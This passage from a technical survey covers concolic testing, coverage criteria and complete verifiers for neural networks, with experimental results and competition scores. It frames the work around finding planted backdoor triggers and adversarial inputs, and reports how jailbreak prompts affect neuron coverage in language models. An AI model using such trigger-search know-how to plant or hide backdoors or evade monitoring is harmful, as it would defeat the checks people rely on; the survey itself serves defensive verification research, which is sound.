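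DeepConcolic did much better than random testing at finding places where the network is very sensitive, meaning two nearby inputs whose outputs differ by more than $c$ times the distance between the inputs. Around one MNIST image, the highest ratio of output difference to input distance was 3.23 among a million random pairs, while DeepConcolic reached 10.38. It used compass search, which tries steps in different directions without derivatives or a constraint solver, so this result supports directed search in general but is only weak evidence about constraint solving.

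All of these searches stay near known images, and each adversarial example is a perturbation of one image, not a universal trigger. The tool also gives no guarantee about what it misses, as *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020) notes when applying it to a vehicle-tracking system. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) considers this kind of concolic testing limited because it represents a network's behavior only through individual neuron activations. A later tool, PyCT, applies concolic testing to small transformers.

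### Solving for one or two pixels

Gopinath and colleagues developed DeepCheck at about the same time but used the solver differently. They kept an image's activation pattern fixed and asked whether changing one or two pixels could change the label, so the path condition had only one or two unknowns. They report that without such simplifications, building the condition for a single path could take considerable time, and even a condition with one unknown could be difficult for a modern SMT solver to solve.

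Their network had four layers of ten neurons and classified MNIST digits with 92% accuracy. On each of ten images, one per digit, the solver found at least one pixel that could change the label, and on the image of a 7 it found 47. To find pairs of pixels that could change the label, they ranked pixels by how strongly each contributed to the network's answer along the image's path, then tried all 741 pairs from the top 39. Between 48 and 651 of these pairs changed the label, depending on the image. On nine of the ten images, the top four pixels included such a pair.

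If the solver finds no solution for a pixel, changing that pixel might still alter the label by switching a ReLU on or off. Testing every possible single-pixel change would settle this. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, an image has about 200,000 such variants, which a network this small can process in seconds, and the test covers every activation pattern. Changing two pixels gives about 20 billion variants, and the solver starts to save work at that point.

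### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Testers use coverage because they assume that a test set with higher coverage is more likely to expose faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) questions this assumption. It finds adversarial examples almost everywhere in the finely divided space that the criteria define. It attributes the faults reported in earlier work to searches aimed at adversarial examples, which on this account would have found the same faults without a coverage goal. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reaches the conclusion in its title.

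Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a larger test on eight networks with up to 563,210 neurons. They gave two standard gradient attacks an extra term that rewards activating more neurons, and generated 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and successful attacks, while 33 showed a negative correlation. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

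This experiment is stronger evidence against using coverage as a goal than against using it as a measurement. An attack with a second objective may well succeed less often, whatever that objective is. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they do not consider neuron coverage useless, and that their warning is about using it as the objective when generating tests.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained models on tests from DeepHunter, a coverage-driven test generator. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), higher coverage did not produce better models, and DeepHunter was less effective than projected gradient descent, a standard gradient attack.

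Defenders of coverage responded with better criteria. A prominent one, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how the activations in a whole layer vary together, and it performed well in its original evaluation in 2023. But in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) observe that NLC departs from two principles: adding a test should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests should not matter. They also question how the original evaluation ranked its test suites.

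The faults in this dispute are mostly adversarial perturbations, which are easy to find near almost any image. Planted triggers are rare, so these results don't directly show how well coverage would find them, but they do remove the main evidence that it would do well.

### Coverage on language models

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on four language models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They began with 1,500 ordinary questions and added 500 prompts of one kind at a time: paraphrases of those questions, plainly harmful requests, or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse such requests). In the attention layers, where each position draws on the others, neuron coverage rose by an average of 3.2% with the paraphrases, 6.2% with the harmful requests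 and 15.2% with the jailbreaks. In the remaining layers, the jailbreaks raised it by only 3.0%.

Jailbreaks therefore activate neurons that ordinary questions leave inactive. But two of the four models had no safety training to bypass, and coverage rose in those too. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates and instructions in the jailbreaks may be part of the reason. If so, coverage partly measures how strange a prompt looks, and a trigger made of ordinary words might hardly affect it.

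They also used neuron activations to classify prompts as normal or jailbreak, with an average accuracy of 93.6%. This is useful for monitoring, but the classifier needs examples of the attacks and doesn't search for unknown triggers.

Language models are too large for several coverage criteria. Boundary coverage, for example, needs each neuron's range over the training data, and storing the internal states for only 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes. The threshold for counting a neuron as active also becomes arbitrary, because Llama 2 and Gemma 2, two of the tested model families, use smooth functions instead of ReLU. Zhou and colleagues set a separate threshold for each model, ranging from 0.1 to 50.

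Another of their measurements shows how quickly paths multiply. They recorded only the most active neuron in each layer, which is a much coarser description than a full activation pattern. Even so, each of the 1,500 ordinary questions produced a different pattern in the attention layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which is close to the worst case for methods that group inputs by path.

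### A trigger behind full coverage

As with ordinary programs, tests can reach full coverage and still miss the bad inputs. In the three-ReLU example, run 5 alone activates every neuron, so neuron coverage is 100%, but its output is a harmless 0.2. The first five runs together also satisfy sign-sign coverage and visit every feasible activation pattern, yet none of their outputs is bad. This is possible because the output varies within a pattern and each test checks only one point in it. A linear program that maximizes the output over the last pattern immediately returns 5.

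Full neuron coverage is also easy to reach on some networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and notes that a network can still make errors on unusual inputs after testing reaches full coverage.

Incomplete coverage can be more informative. After the first four runs, neuron coverage is 67%, and the inactive neuron is $h_3$, which carries the trigger. Inactive neurons are therefore worth investigating, but there may be very many of them. *DeepXplore* reports that the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three ordinary classifiers.

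A trigger doesn't need a dedicated neuron either. If we remove $h_3$ from the example and make the output $100(h_1+h_2)-15$, the bad inputs stay the same. The tests (0.95, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.95) now activate every neuron, and both give an output of −10. Neuron coverage is therefore 100%, although no test activates the two neurons together. To rule out a trigger, a solver has to bound the worst output in every feasible pattern, or discard many patterns at once, as verifiers based on branch and bound do.

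## Concolic testing of small transformers

The conditions along any one path through a ReLU network are linear, so a solver can handle them. Transformers also contain attention layers, which remain nonlinear even after a concolic tester has selected a path.

### Why attention resists path exploration

An attention layer starts with one vector for each position in the input. It multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query and the other's key. Softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the position's output is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ for the length of a key, the layer computes

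$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

A layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) defines a transformer as a stack of alternating attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons, which are small ordinary networks that process each position separately.

Queries and keys both depend on the input, so the scores contain products of unknowns. Even if only one input number $v$ is unknown, a score can contain $v^2$, and the next layer multiplies such expressions again. Solvers are much slower on these formulas than on linear ones. The exponentials in softmax are even harder, because many solvers support them only approximately or not at all.

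Softmax also has no branches, so every input to a network built only from attention would follow the same path. Grouping inputs by path would therefore achieve nothing, and the formula for that path would be too complicated to solve. In a large ReLU network, the obstacle is instead that there are too many paths to explore.

### Rewriting attention for a concolic tester

PyCT, a concolic tester for Python programs, replaces an input number with an object that carries both the number and a formula. Chen and colleagues, who built ConcoLixir on top of PyCT, explain that library code often returns a plain number without the formula. Neural networks normally run on such libraries, so PyCT can follow a network only after someone has rewritten it in plain Python.

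*Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* (Yu, Chi and Chen, 2024) does this for convolutional and recurrent networks. It writes tanh, a smooth activation function, as a series of tests on its argument $z$, such as whether $z$ is at least 3 or at most −3. In the paper's worked example, $z$ is 0.948, so $e^z$ is 2.58. The tool treats 2.58 as a constant and requires it to lie between $1+z$ and $1+2z$. Together with an earlier condition that $z$ is at most 1, this confines $z$ to between 0.79 and 1. The true exponential runs from 2.20 to 2.72 over that range, so the approximation is fairly close on that path.

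Yu's group later extended PyCT to transformers, with attention written as loops over individual numbers. The branches come mainly from finding the largest score in each row, which programs subtract before exponentiating to prevent overflow. The subtraction doesn't change the result of softmax. A loop finds the largest score by comparing each one with the largest so far, and PyCT treats each comparison as a branch.

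These branches differ from those in a ReLU because softmax computes the same smooth function whichever score is largest, so its behavior does not change abruptly when the input crosses a branch boundary. The position that receives the most weight does change, which makes the boundary a plausible place to look for a different label, though not a natural way to divide up the model's behavior.

For the exponentials, PyCT passes on the concrete number and drops the formula, this time without the extra condition from 2024. The attention weights then appear in all later formulas as constants, which makes those formulas much easier to solve. With one unknown $v$, the values are linear in $v$ and the weights are constant, so the layer's output is linear again, and the scores in the next layer are at most quadratic in $v$. But the later formulas are accurate only while the true attention weights stay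 close to those constants.

### A run with two positions

The group illustrates the method on a toy transformer with a single attention layer. The input has two positions holding the numbers 2 and 1, and the model assigns it the label 9. PyCT treats the first number as an unknown $v$, and the scores become

$$S=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}3(v+1)^2 & 6(v+1)\\ 6(v+1) & 12\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $v=2$, the rows of the score matrix are (27, 18) and (18, 12). The first score is larger in both rows, so the path condition is $6(v+1)\le 3(v+1)^2$ and $12\le 6(v+1)$. PyCT keeps the first condition and negates the second, which leaves $v\le -1$. The solver returns $v=-3$. PyCT then runs the original model on −3 and 1, and the label changes to 8.

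In the same example, treating the weights as constant can cause a large error. At $v=2$, the second position gives 98.6% of its weight to the first position, so PyCT's formula for the first entry of that position's output is about $0.986(v+1)+0.028$. At $v=-3$ the formula gives −1.94, but the true value is 2, because nearly all the weight in the real model has moved to the second position.

If a later branch depended on this entry, the solver would use the wrong number. It might propose an input that doesn't take the intended branch, which does little harm because PyCT reruns the original model on every candidate and reports only real label changes. It might also declare a branch impossible when some real input would take it, and no rerun would catch that mistake. A search that ends without a label change therefore doesn't prove that no input would cause one, even if PyCT has tried every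 pending branch.

### Choosing which branch to solve first

A single run can leave thousands of branches pending. The group's one-layer transformer treats each of an image's 1,024 pixels as a position. If one pixel is unknown, it affects a full row and column of the score matrix, so at least about 2,000 comparisons in each head depend on it.

PyCT ranks these branches with SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs or neurons according to how much each contributed, compared with a set of background examples. The group used 30 background images, three from each class, and computed the values once per tested image. For models whose layers don't form a simple chain, it used a cheaper substitute: the gradient at each neuron multiplied by the difference between the neuron's value and its background average. With $s$ for the SHAP value attached to a branch and $L$ for the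 length of its path, the priority is

$$(1-\alpha)\log_{10}\big(|s|+10^{-12}\big)-\alpha\log_{10}(L+1).$$

A small $\alpha$ favors branches that strongly influence the prediction, and a large $\alpha$ favors short paths, which are usually faster to solve. The main experiment used $\alpha=0.6$.

### Results on five image classifiers

The group tested three small transformers and two standard convolutional networks on the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10. PyCT could change one of the 3,072 color values in each image and had 900 seconds per image on a desktop computer. The group compared it with differential evolution, which maintains a population of candidate changes and recombines the best ones, using only the model's outputs.

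| Model | Parameters | Label changes, differential evolution | Label changes, PyCT | Mean time, PyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 4 of 100 | 46 of 100 | 470 s |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 8 of 100 | 54 of 100 | 272 s |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 9 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 327 s |
| ResNet18 | 11,183,562 | 21 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 500 s |
| VGG16 | 14,995,146 | 33 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 439 s |

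In total, PyCT succeeded in 300 of 500 cases and differential evolution in 75. In 236 cases only PyCT succeeded, and in 11 only differential evolution did, so the difference is far too large to be chance. PyCT also did better on the two convolutional networks than on transformers with far fewer parameters. With one free input, the number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a model is to attack this way.

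The comparison with differential evolution favors PyCT, though, because PyCT reads the model's weights and its SHAP values draw on gradients, while differential evolution has access to neither. Gradient search has the same access as PyCT and would have been the natural comparison, but the group did not include it. The results therefore support using the model's internals, but provide little evidence about whether a solver uses them better than gradient search does.

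To check whether choosing the right coordinate explains the success, the group put random values on the coordinate that SHAP had selected in the two-layer transformer. The label changed in only 1 to 5% of 100 tests, so the value matters too, and PyCT is much better than chance at finding a value that changes the label.

But enumeration is feasible here, as it was for DeepCheck's single-pixel changes. Trying all 256 levels of each coordinate, one coordinate at a time, takes 786,432 runs. These fit into 900 seconds at about 870 runs a second, which is a modest rate for models this small.

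The success criterion is also fairly lenient. The label only has to differ from the model's original answer, and the group included images that the model had already misclassified, so some of the changes may have corrected an error. Each change applies to one image, and the group did not look for universal triggers. None of the models contained a planted backdoor.

### How much the SHAP ranking helps

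The group tested the ranking itself on the two-layer transformer, with a longer time limit of 1,800 seconds. The table compares different values of $\alpha$ with a plain queue, which solves branches in the order PyCT finds them. The median times include the attempts that timed out.

| Order of branches | Label changes | Median time | Median path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain queue | 56 of 100 | 468 s | 746 |
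| SHAP only ($\alpha=0$) | 40 of 100 | 1,800 s | 1,029 |
| Mixed ($\alpha=0.4$) | 58 of 100 | 232 s | 456 |
| Mixed ($\alpha=0.6$) | 60 of 100 | 230 s | 285 |
| Path length only ($\alpha=1$) | 60 of 100 | 239 s | 258 |

The mixed ranking halves the median time compared with the plain queue. Ranking by path length alone also roughly halves it, with the same number of successes. Adding SHAP saves about eight more seconds, but the times exclude the computation of the SHAP values, which the group did not record, so this advantage may disappear. The group also chose $\alpha$ from results on the same 100 images. Ranking by SHAP alone is worse than not ranking, because the most influential branches often lie deep in the network at the end of long paths. This evidence supports solving short paths first.

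### Two copies of one network

Concolic testing can also search for unfair decisions. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, tested 25 small ReLU classifiers that make decisions from personal data. A violation is a pair of records that differ only in a protected attribute, such as race, age or sex, but receive different labels. Like a trigger, a violation may exist for very few inputs.

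In the simpler version of the method, PyCT takes an existing record and treats only the protected attribute as unknown. It found violations in 23 of the 25 models. Fairify, a verifier built for this purpose, found them in 19 with a limit of 1,800 seconds. Five models had violations that only PyCT found, and one had violations that only Fairify found. PyCT took more than 1,800 seconds on two of those five, although the two tools' times are measured slightly differently.

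PyCT found rare violations in four models for which random sampling had put the violation rate at 0%. The hardest of the four took 590 starting records and more than 147,000 unsatisfiable queries. But PyCT can also miss violations. On a fifth model, it tried 1,500 records and all 15,000 queries were unsatisfiable, yet Fairify found a violation. Each PyCT query had kept the rest of the record fixed, so the search had covered only those 1,500 people.

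To remove this restriction, Huang and colleagues built PyFair, which joins two copies of the network. Both copies receive the same unknown values for the ordinary attributes, but each has its own unknown value for the protected ones. A final test checks whether the two labels differ:

$$\widetilde M(p,n,p')=1 \iff C(p,n)\neq C(p',n),$$

where $C$ is the classifier, $n$ the ordinary attributes, and $p$ and $p'$ the two versions of the protected ones. The original network treats some pair unfairly exactly when an input with $p\neq p'$ makes this combined network output 1. In a small example with two attributes, PyFair finds such a pair in its seventh iteration: the records (1, 2) and (0, 2) get different labels.

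PyFair found violations in 15 of 17 combined networks. It also found them in three models that had been retrained to reduce bias, which had lowered the sampled violation rate from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%. Each of these searches took between four and seven hours.

Unlike the transformer search, PyFair can prove that no violation exists, provided that it encodes the classifier's decisions exactly and explores every feasible path. Huang and colleagues tested this on five networks they had made fair by cutting the connections from the protected attribute. PyFair verified two of them within the 1,800-second limit, one in 40 seconds and the other in 1,798. The first run on these two networks left 20 and 22 branches pending, compared with 102 to 248 on the three that PyFair could not finish. These are modest results, because anyone who knew about the cut connections could immediately confirm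 that all five networks were fair.

To find a universal trigger, a solver would need the same construction with one copy for each prompt. Two copies square the maximum number of activation patterns, and a hundred raise it to the hundredth power.

### No concolic test of a generative language model

A literature search found no study that ran a concolic tester on a generative language model. The transformers PyCT has tested are image classifiers, while ConcoLixir and similar tools use a language model to help test other programs. Work on coverage comes closer, but *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) describes neuron coverage on transformer-based language models as largely unexplored.

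Size is one obstacle. Khilar's backdoored model has 360 million parameters, which is small for a language model but about 900 times as many as the largest transformer in PyCT's experiments. PyCT also processes numbers one at a time in Python loops, which is far slower than using the libraries that normally run such models.

Text inputs add another difficulty because changing a token replaces a whole vector of numbers with another from a fixed table, whereas a pixel can change slightly on its own. A solver would have to treat each number in the vector as an unknown and require that together they match an entry in the table. This would be worthwhile only if the solver could do it for several tokens at once, since enumeration can already handle triggers of one or two tokens on a single prompt.

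## Complete verifiers: exact solvers and branch and bound

Concolic testers solve for one activation pattern at a time, so they cannot cover a network with more reachable patterns than a computer could list. A verifier instead puts a whole region of inputs into one query without fixing which ReLUs are active. In the three-ReLU network, for example, the output is 0 whenever $h_3$ is inactive, whatever the other two ReLUs do. This settles four of the five feasible patterns, which the concolic search visited one by one. In the version with ten inputs, the same argument settles 1,024 of the 1,025 patterns. A complete verifier looks at smaller groups of patterns only where such arguments fail.

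### Two exact encodings

An exact encoding translates the network into constraints without approximation. The weighted sums are already linear, so the only difficulty is the ReLU. If $u$ is again a neuron's value before the ReLU and $v$ is its value after, the solver must consider both the active case, $v=u$, and the inactive case, $v=0$.

Reluplex, an SMT solver that Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2017, delays this choice as long as possible. It first treats $u$ and $v$ as unrelated unknowns and satisfies only the linear constraints, using simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Then it looks for ReLUs whose values of $u$ and $v$ are inconsistent and repairs them one at a time by changing $u$ or $v$. If the same ReLU repeatedly needs repair, Reluplex splits the query into two cases, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive.

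Suppose we ask whether the three-ReLU network's output can exceed 1. The solver might start with $x_1=x_2=0.5$ and $h_1=h_2=0.1$. These values satisfy the linear constraints and give an output of 5, but they are inconsistent because the first ReLU receives −0.4 at $x_1=0.5$ and should output 0. Raising its input to 0.1 fixes the mismatch and moves $x_1$ to 1. The same repair moves $x_2$ to 1. All the values now match, so the solver has found the counterexample (1, 1) without splitting. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, adds tighter bounds on each value and can divide the input region among several processors.

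The other encoding uses mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some unknowns restricted to whole numbers. Each ReLU gets an unknown $a$ that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. If $u$ always lies between $L<0$ and $H>0$, four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

$$v\ge 0,\qquad v\ge u,\qquad v\le Ha,\qquad v\le u-L(1-a).$$

The second and fourth inequalities force $v=u$ when $a=1$, and the first and third force $v=0$ when $a=0$. For $h_1$ in the example, $L=-0.9$ and $H=0.1$. Maximizing $100h_3$ under these constraints returns 5, the worst output on the square, and an input that produces it.

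### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no algorithm finds one quickly in every case unless P = NP. The reason is that a network can encode any logical formula. Take the clause "p or q or not r", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The value

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r-p-q)$$

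is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One such ReLU per clause checks a whole formula. Two more per variable compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(p)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2p-1)$, which is positive for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, so the network can reject fractional inputs. Its bad inputs are then exactly the assignments that make the formula true. One hidden layer is enough for this, so shallow networks can be hard too.

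The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, one benchmark consisted of 100 networks encoding random formulas of this kind, with up to 100 variables and $10^{30}$ possible assignments. Three tools solved all 100. A fourth, PyRAT, found all 50 counterexamples but completed only 9 of the 50 proofs. Verifiers have also improved greatly on ordinary networks. Early verifiers took from seconds to days on a set of 186 queries about aircraft collision avoidance, and didn't finish some of them. In 2025, three tools solved every query within the 116-second limit. Each of those networks has only 300 ReLUs and five inputs.

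The difficulty of verification also depends on how the network is represented. The ReluSplitter tool rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify, and only one competitor solved more than 35% of the resulting tasks.

### Bounds on a whole region

Exact encodings are slow on large networks, so modern verifiers first use faster approximations. The simplest are interval bounds, which use the lower and upper limits of each value in a layer to calculate the limits of a weighted sum. The sum's upper limit uses the upper limit of each value with a positive weight and the lower limit of each value with a negative weight. In the three-ReLU network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 0.1, so the input to $h_3$ lies between −0.15 and 0.05, and the output lies between 0 and 5.

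These limits are always valid but often too wide, because interval arithmetic does not track when two values depend on the same input. If the example instead used $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1-x_1)$, then $h_1$ would be positive only for $x_1$ above 0.9 and $h_2$ only for $x_1$ below 0.1. They could never be positive together, so $h_3$ would never become active and the output would always be 0. Interval bounds would still allow both to reach 0.1 at once, giving an upper bound of 5 and a false alarm.

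A linear relaxation keeps track of the dependence. Dropping the requirement that $a$ be a whole number turns the four inequalities above into a triangle around the ReLU's graph:

$$v\ge 0,\qquad v\ge u,\qquad v\le \frac{H(u-L)}{H-L}.$$

In the changed network this gives $h_1\le 0.1x_1$ and $h_2\le 0.1(1-x_1)$. The $x_1$ terms cancel in the sum, so $h_1+h_2\le 0.1$, but $h_3$ is active only if this sum exceeds 0.15. We can therefore prove the network safe from the linear bounds without checking any pattern.

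If $u$ can't change sign within the region, the ReLU is called stable and needs no relaxation, because it is linear there. The smaller the region, the more ReLUs are stable. This is why a verifier can sometimes handle an enormous network when it is checking small changes to one image.

### Splitting until the bounds suffice

When a bound fails to prove the property, the network may have a counterexample, or the approximation may be too loose. Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the region and bounding each part separately. The table shows the procedure on the original three-ReLU network, using interval bounds and treating an output above 1 as bad.

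| Part of the square | Bounds on the output | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 to 5 | Split at $x_1=0.95$ |
| $x_1\le 0.95$ | 0 to 0 | Safe, discard |
| $x_1\ge 0.95$ | 0 to 5 | Split at $x_2=0.95$ |
| $x_1\ge 0.95$, $x_2\le 0.95$ | 0 to 0 | Safe, discard |
| $x_1\ge 0.95$, $x_2\ge 0.95$ | 0 to 5 | Run the network at (1, 1): output 5, counterexample |

The verifier has proved that the two discarded parts, which cover 99.75% of the square, contain no bad input. We chose 0.95 by hand to keep the table short. A tool that always halves the longer side takes eight splits to reach a similar corner. With linear bounds, it would need no splits, because they give an upper bound of $2.5(x_1+x_2)$ on the output. This bound is highest at (1, 1), and running the network there confirms the counterexample.

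Splitting the input ranges works well when there are only a few inputs. For images, verifiers usually split on a ReLU instead and bound the active and inactive cases separately. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear, and a linear program can decide exactly whether the property holds. The method is therefore complete, at least in exact arithmetic, but in the worst case it visits every combination of ReLU states.

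The most successful tool of this type is α,β-CROWN. It usually begins with a gradient attack, because finding a counterexample would end the search. If the attack fails, the tool computes linear bounds for the whole region. It then splits the region into parts by fixing the signs of ReLU inputs that the bounds leave undetermined. It bounds many parts in parallel on a GPU and discards those it proves safe. The run ends when the tool has proved every part safe, found a counterexample, or reached the time limit.

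The two Greek letters stand for numbers that the tool adjusts to tighten its bounds. For any α between 0 and 1, the inequality $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)\ge\alpha u$ holds, so the tool can pick a different α for each unstable ReLU and improve it by gradient ascent. A bad choice makes the bound looser but never wrong. β brings in the constraint that a split adds. Let $m(x)$ be a safety margin that must stay positive on the region $X$. In the part where some ReLU is active, $u(x)\ge 0$, and therefore

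$$\min_{x\in X,\ u(x)\ge 0} m(x)\ \ge\ \max_{\beta\ge 0}\ \min_{x\in X}\big(m(x)-\beta u(x)\big).$$

The right-hand side has no constraint on $u$, so ordinary bound propagation can bound it for any β. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN passes its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

The order of the splits matters mainly when a counterexample exists, because a proof requires the verifier to deal with every part regardless of order. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network where a verifier using the usual order examines seven parts before it finds a counterexample. It examines five if it goes first to the part with the worst bound. On 690 problems with image classifiers, the paper's tool was up to 80 times as fast as existing methods, and it did best on problems that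 turned out to have a counterexample.

### Learning from conflicts

Branch and bound can repeat the same failed reasoning in many parts of the search. NeuralSAT avoids some of this repetition with a technique from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. It treats the state of each ReLU as a true-or-false variable. After choosing some states, it uses bounds to check whether any input that produces those states can violate the property. If none can, it identifies which choices caused the conflict and adds a rule that forbids that combination.

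In the three-ReLU network, a bad output requires $h_3$ to be active. If NeuralSAT also sets $h_1$ to inactive, $h_2$ alone contributes at most 0.1, which is too little to activate $h_3$. NeuralSAT therefore learns the rule "$h_1$ active or $h_3$ inactive". Since $h_3$ must be active, $h_1$ must be too, whatever the state of $h_2$. With ten inputs, a rule like this removes every combination of the other nine ReLUs in one step. How much this helps on a real network depends on whether conflicts can be traced to so few ReLUs.

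### The verification competition

The annual competition is the best evidence of what these tools can do. Its organizers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and the time limits within a benchmark normally total at most six hours. Each benchmark counts equally toward the final score. The regular track consists of benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for, and the extended track contains the rest.

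In 2025, seven tools completed the evaluation on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first in the regular track with 1,566.9 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. Of the 2,699 tasks in that track, α,β-CROWN proved 55%, refuted 40%, and ran out of time or stopped without an answer on the other 5%. In the extended track, it proved 66% of 749 tasks, refuted 15% and left 19% unresolved.

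These averages make the tools look better than they are, because 1,080 of the regular tasks involve text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some individual benchmarks.

| Benchmark, 2025 | Largest network, parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
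| Image generation (cGAN) | 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 1.7 million | about 12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a task is. VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 tasks on it, but each task concerned changes to a single image, and some let only one pixel vary. The CIFAR-100 networks are far smaller, yet more than a third of their tasks went unsolved. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excluded tasks that simple linear bounds could prove, so only harder ones were left.

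The dedicated transformer benchmark used two models with two or three layers. Its designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads and replaced the standard layer normalization with a type that is easier to verify. The tasks allowed each color value to change by one brightness level out of 255. The other two tools that solved any of these tasks each solved at most 83 of the 200.

In the text benchmark, the verifier checked a small network that classifies sentences from lists of 30 numbers. A separate model had already turned each sentence into its list, so the check didn't cover a language model's computation. Each input region was a box around the lists for a sentence's paraphrases. A counterexample is therefore a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence.

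Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, when 13 tools competed on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. It proved 59% of 3,373 regular tasks, refuted 35% and left 6% open. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. It solved 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner, with no incorrect results. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, α,β-CROWN's share of solved tasks rose from 64.5% in 2025 to 80%.

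Hard tasks are still common, even on networks trained so that a verifier could prove them robust. In a test outside the competition, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks on six such image classifiers. It timed out on 5% of tasks overall and on 14% for the worst network. Running several verifiers may help with the unsolved tasks. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* finds that the best tools tend to solve different tasks and that none is consistently ahead of the rest.

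A change in the competition's file format may matter more for universal triggers than the scores do. The 2026 version can describe properties that involve several copies of a network, which is necessary when searching for one trigger that works across many prompts. Four of the six extended benchmarks existed only in this format.

### Counterexamples and proofs

A verifier earns the same points for a counterexample as for a proof, even though gradient search can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting.

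| Regular track, 2026 | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. On CIFAR-100, both found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also produced 127 proofs and SuperSimple none. Complete search found more counterexamples on the aircraft networks, 47 against 38, but overall these tools mostly add proofs that no counterexample exists. The results don't separate the counterexamples α,β-CROWN found with its opening attack from those it found by branch and bound, so its total of 1,182 is weak evidence that the solver finds inputs that gradient-based attacks miss.

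Some answers that the competition counts as "verified" aren't proofs. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports safety if it finds no violation. NNV uses exact methods on some tasks, but it also has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

The 2025 results show how much this can distort a ranking. Under the main scoring, NNV received credit for verifying 190 CIFAR-100 tasks and α,β-CROWN for finding counterexamples in 29. There were only 200 tasks, so at least 19 must have counted as both safe and unsafe. Under a second scoring, which allowed a tiny numerical error in counterexamples, NNV was penalized for exactly 19. On the text benchmark, the same change raised SobolBox's penalties from 21 to 403.

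### When a verifier is wrong

Even a tool that is sound in theory can contain bugs. In 2023, Marabou reported every task in the transformer benchmark as verified. No other tool had a counterexample, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested for such errors with 26 small networks that contain 206 planted counterexamples. It included only counterexamples that strong gradient attacks had failed to find, including an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. Each input had 10 to 75 numbers, and each verifier had 100 seconds per task.

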